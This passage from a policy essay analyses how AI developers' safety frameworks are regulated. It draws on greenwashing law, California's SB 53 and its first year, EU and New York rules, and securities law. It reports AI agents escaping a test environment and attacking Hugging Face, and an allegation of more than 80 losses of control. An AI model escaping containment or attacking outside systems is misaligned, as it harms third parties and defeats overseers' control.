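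The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" would fail this test because it has no amount, deadline or independent expert. But the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, points out that the directive covers only what businesses tell consumers. A similar rule for AI might not cover a safety framework written for governments and researchers.

A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have made companies submit their environmental claims to independent verification. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites research that found more than half of green claims vague or misleading and some 40% completely unfounded. On 20 June 2025 the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025) reports that the largest group in the European Parliament had called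 for this two days earlier, citing overly complex procedures. The negotiators' next meeting did not take place. The Commission's 2026 work programme still listed the proposal as pending, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its Green Guides in 1992 and revised them in 2012. In the guides, the FTC warns companies against broad claims such as "green" and advises them to make sure that every reasonable interpretation of a claim is true. The guides are only advice, so the FTC must still prove in each case that a claim was deceptive.

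Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in June 2024. The sweets maker Katjes had advertised that its production was "climate neutral", which could mean either that it had cut its emissions or that it had paid for offsets. The court held that Katjes had to explain which in the advertisement itself. A company that uses an ambiguous term in its advertising in Germany therefore takes a legal risk.

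Three months earlier, the District Court of Amsterdam had ruled that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the airline KLM were misleading. Some were vague, and others overstated the benefits of measures such as tree planting. KLM had already stopped using the claims, and the court did not order it to correct them. Other advertisers could learn from the ruling what to avoid, but KLM faced few consequences beyond legal fees and embarrassment.

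### Companies that stop talking

Some companies say less about their environmental work than they could, a practice known as greenhushing. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets beyond the required minimum. South Pole sells climate advice, and its survey cannot show why a company stayed quiet. The company might fear a lawsuit or a political backlash, or expect to miss its target.

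Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond (2017) compared the sustainability practices of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with their websites, which mentioned only 30% of the practices. The researchers attributed this mainly to the owners' ideas about what guests wanted to hear, so the law was not a major cause.

Greenhushing is therefore real, but there is only weak evidence that legal rules cause it, and the new EU rules are too recent to have added much evidence. The worry that they could cause it is still reasonable, because companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model stay silent when half-truths are punished. A large AI developer in California cannot respond by publishing nothing, because the law requires it to publish a framework, so the closest lawful alternative to silence is a vague framework.

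### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The table summarises the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws.

| Subject | Duty | Limit |
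|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it | The developer only has to describe its approach to each topic |
| Changes | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Nobody has to approve the change |
| New models | Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them | The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why |
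| Internal use | Send the state a summary of risk assessments every three months | The developer may set another reasonable schedule, and the public cannot request the summaries |
| Statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm |
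| Whistleblowers | Do not punish covered staff for reporting dangers or violations, and give them an anonymous channel | "Covered" staff are those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. A California Assembly analysis lists late amendments that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the exemption for good faith and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. One draft would have required yearly third-party compliance audits starting in 2030. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without these audits, enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.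 ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but its description matches the law's text.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised how narrowly SB 53 defines the staff it protects. The gap in protection is smaller than the title suggests, because an older California law protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal is the least protected.

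### The first year of SB 53

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework it uses to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, in preview and final form, and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, called these omissions violations.

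OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of the framework's assessments and their results with each new model, so outsiders could see that something was missing. The precise promise and the duty to report on it made a possible breach visible within weeks. If a court found three violations, the fine would be at most $3 million.

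SB 53 worked less well in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

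The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the proposal would close a gap in the law.

California sued OpenAI in November. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as closely monitored and its test environments as secure. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. The two figures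 may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that an investigator with subpoenas can learn things that voluntary disclosure leaves out.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may argue that words like "robust" are too vague to be false. The nuisance claim avoids that problem because it depends on whether OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, regardless of what the company promised. Four days earlier, several nonprofits sued five developers under the unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the court to order changes in conduct and does not seek damages.

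Much of SB 53's implementation was still undecided in November. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list several open choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They see the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policies, and by that standard a modest first year is not a failure. They also want California to build up its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

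Eight days later, California Governor Newsom announced recommendations that would change the law's basic approach (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, but Newsom had already signed two related laws, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a register of AI auditors.

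### Brussels and New York

The EU gives developers less freedom over what their safety frameworks contain. Under its AI Act, a developer of the most capable models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

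The public may see less of these frameworks. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the one it prepared under the EU code, and the same document serves as its full framework in California. Giving details to a regulator in confidence eases security and some legal concerns, but readers must then trust the regulator to notice a weak promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law based on frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

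### How enforcement can reward vague wording

SB 53 punishes a developer that breaks its own framework, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is hard to break. Even an honest company therefore has a reason to avoid precise wording, because its staff could break a precise promise by mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation, which gives lawyers another reason for caution.

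An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. A precise promise earns a developer extra trust worth $4 million, and a vague one earns nothing. A careful developer has a 5% chance of breaking the precise promise by accident, and a careless one has a 50% chance. Outsiders detect every breach of the precise promise and no breach of the vague one. The cost of a breach includes fines, legal fees and lost business.

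| Cost of a breach | Careful developer's choice | Careless developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Precise | Precise |
| $20 million | Precise | Vague |
| $100 million | Vague | Vague |

Enforcement is useful with a $20 million penalty. The careful developer expects to lose $1 million and still makes a precise promise, while the careless one would expect to lose $10 million and switches to vague wording. Outsiders can then treat vagueness as a warning. If the careless developer could become careful for $2 million, it would gain by doing so. With a $100 million penalty, both developers prefer to be vague, so outsiders learn nothing from the wording.

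The perverse effect is therefore not inevitable. In this example, it disappears for the careful developer when a breach costs less than $80 million. But if readers trust vague promises as much as precise ones, any penalty makes both developers choose vagueness. In the Tilburg experiment, followers responded to vague messages much as they did to precise ones.

Developers' behaviour is consistent with the worry. The law enforces Anthropic's thinner compliance document, not its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is likewise designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. OpenAI published the Governance Framework in May, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 by not following the Preparedness Framework. The accusation may not have been the reason, since OpenAI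 also had to prepare for the EU code.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. This is true of the document the law requires, because the developer must publish and justify any material change to it. The duty to justify changes does not cover a developer's voluntary commitments. It therefore did not apply when Anthropic later weakened its voluntary promise to pause, although Anthropic made that change openly.

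A voluntary policy still carries some legal risk. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A developer could break the law by falsely writing in a blog post that it tested a model before release. But a sincere promise to test the next model does not become a false statement merely because the developer later changes its mind.

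### Making vague promises cost more

Regulators could require minimum content. SB 53 lists ten topics, including how a developer sets danger thresholds, but a developer could write a paragraph on each without committing itself to much. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gave the law two points out of five for governance, partly because it only requires developers to describe their approach.

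Suppose a regulator in the example fines a developer $10 million for a vague framework. When a breach costs $100 million, the careful developer now prefers to be precise, because it expects to lose $5 million from accidental breaches and gain $4 million in trust, a net loss smaller than the fine. The careless developer still prefers to pay the fine, since a precise promise would cost it $50 million on average. A vague framework therefore again indicates that the developer is careless, although a regulator with the power to reject the framework could do better by rejecting it than by letting the developer pay.

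The difficulty is deciding what to require, since a badly chosen danger threshold could remain in force for years. But a regulator could already require developers to name:

- the tests they will run and how long before release;
- the person who can stop a release;
- the action they will take if a model crosses a threshold;
- the date by which they will publish the results.

All four are process commitments. Like Responsible Care's certificates, they would not guarantee good results, but they would prevent the emptiest frameworks.

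Standard definitions would make promises easier to compare, but they can leave out serious events. SB 53 defines an incident fairly precisely, yet its definition excluded the Hugging Face attack, which California later described as a danger to the public. A better definition would count any unauthorised entry into somebody else's system, whether or not anyone suffered harm. Officials would then receive more trivial reports and would need a way to sort them.

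Lawmakers could also copy the German approach to ambiguous words. If courts held a developer to every reasonable reading of its commitments, as the Green Guides do for environmental claims, it would gain less by calling its own wording ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer might respond by adding conditions until only one undemanding reading remained, but readers could then at least see how little it had promised.

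Requiring developers to report on each promise, with evidence, after every release would expose omissions. SB 53 comes close by requiring a summary of the steps taken to fulfil the framework, but a summary can leave out unfavourable details.

Such a duty would penalise the developers that promise most unless the law also set minimum commitments. The penalty should also be much heavier for a false report than for an admitted failure. Otherwise a developer that missed a test would have good reason to hide it, as companies did with their climate targets. But if admitting a failure had no consequences, developers could break promises and simply say so, so a regulator would still need to penalise breaches of the required minimum.

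### Safety statements to investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its safety statements now also matter under securities law. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness and that the falsehood caused them a loss. The fraud rules also cover private companies that sell shares.

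American courts distinguish statements of fact from puffery, which is praise too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the health insurer Cigna, which had told investors that it had compliance procedures and expected to devote significant resources to compliance. Regulators had found serious failures, but the court considered the statements too generic to mislead anyone. Courts would probably treat a promise of "sufficient resources" for AI safety the same way.

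| Statement by a developer | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Puffery |
| "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" | Fact, and actionable if false and important to investors |
| "We believe the risk is low" | Opinion, but misleading if the company does not believe it or leaves out facts that undermine its basis |
| "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" | A promise, which misleads if the company never meant to keep it |

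A listed company gets extra legal protection for statements about the future if it adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so a pledge in Anthropic's offering documents carries more legal risk than the same pledge made a year later.

Enforcement against "AI washing" has concentrated on claims investigators could check. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. Delphia had said its software used clients' data to choose investments, and the SEC found that it did not. The Delphia case is a useful precedent for false claims about which tests a developer ran, but much less useful for claims that a model is safe.

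A case about aircraft is closer to AI safety. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", a claim that could pass for puffery. But according to the SEC, Boeing already knew that part of the flight control system posed a safety problem and planned to redesign it. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. A developer could face a similar case if it called its model safe after an internal test had revealed a specific danger.

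Under US securities law, a company is safer saying nothing than telling a half-truth. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided unanimously, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that investors cannot use the main fraud rule against a pure omission, though they can use it against a half-truth. The law therefore penalises half-truths much as the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model does, and a developer's lawyers may well advise it to cut a safety statement rather than complete it.

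Investors may also have no reason to sue. Share prices did not detectably fall when companies missed their climate targets, and shareholders who have lost nothing cannot recover damages. If a developer skips a promised test and the model sells well, its shareholders may gain. The SEC can act without showing that anyone lost money, but its job is to protect investors, and most people an unsafe model could harm own no shares in its developer.
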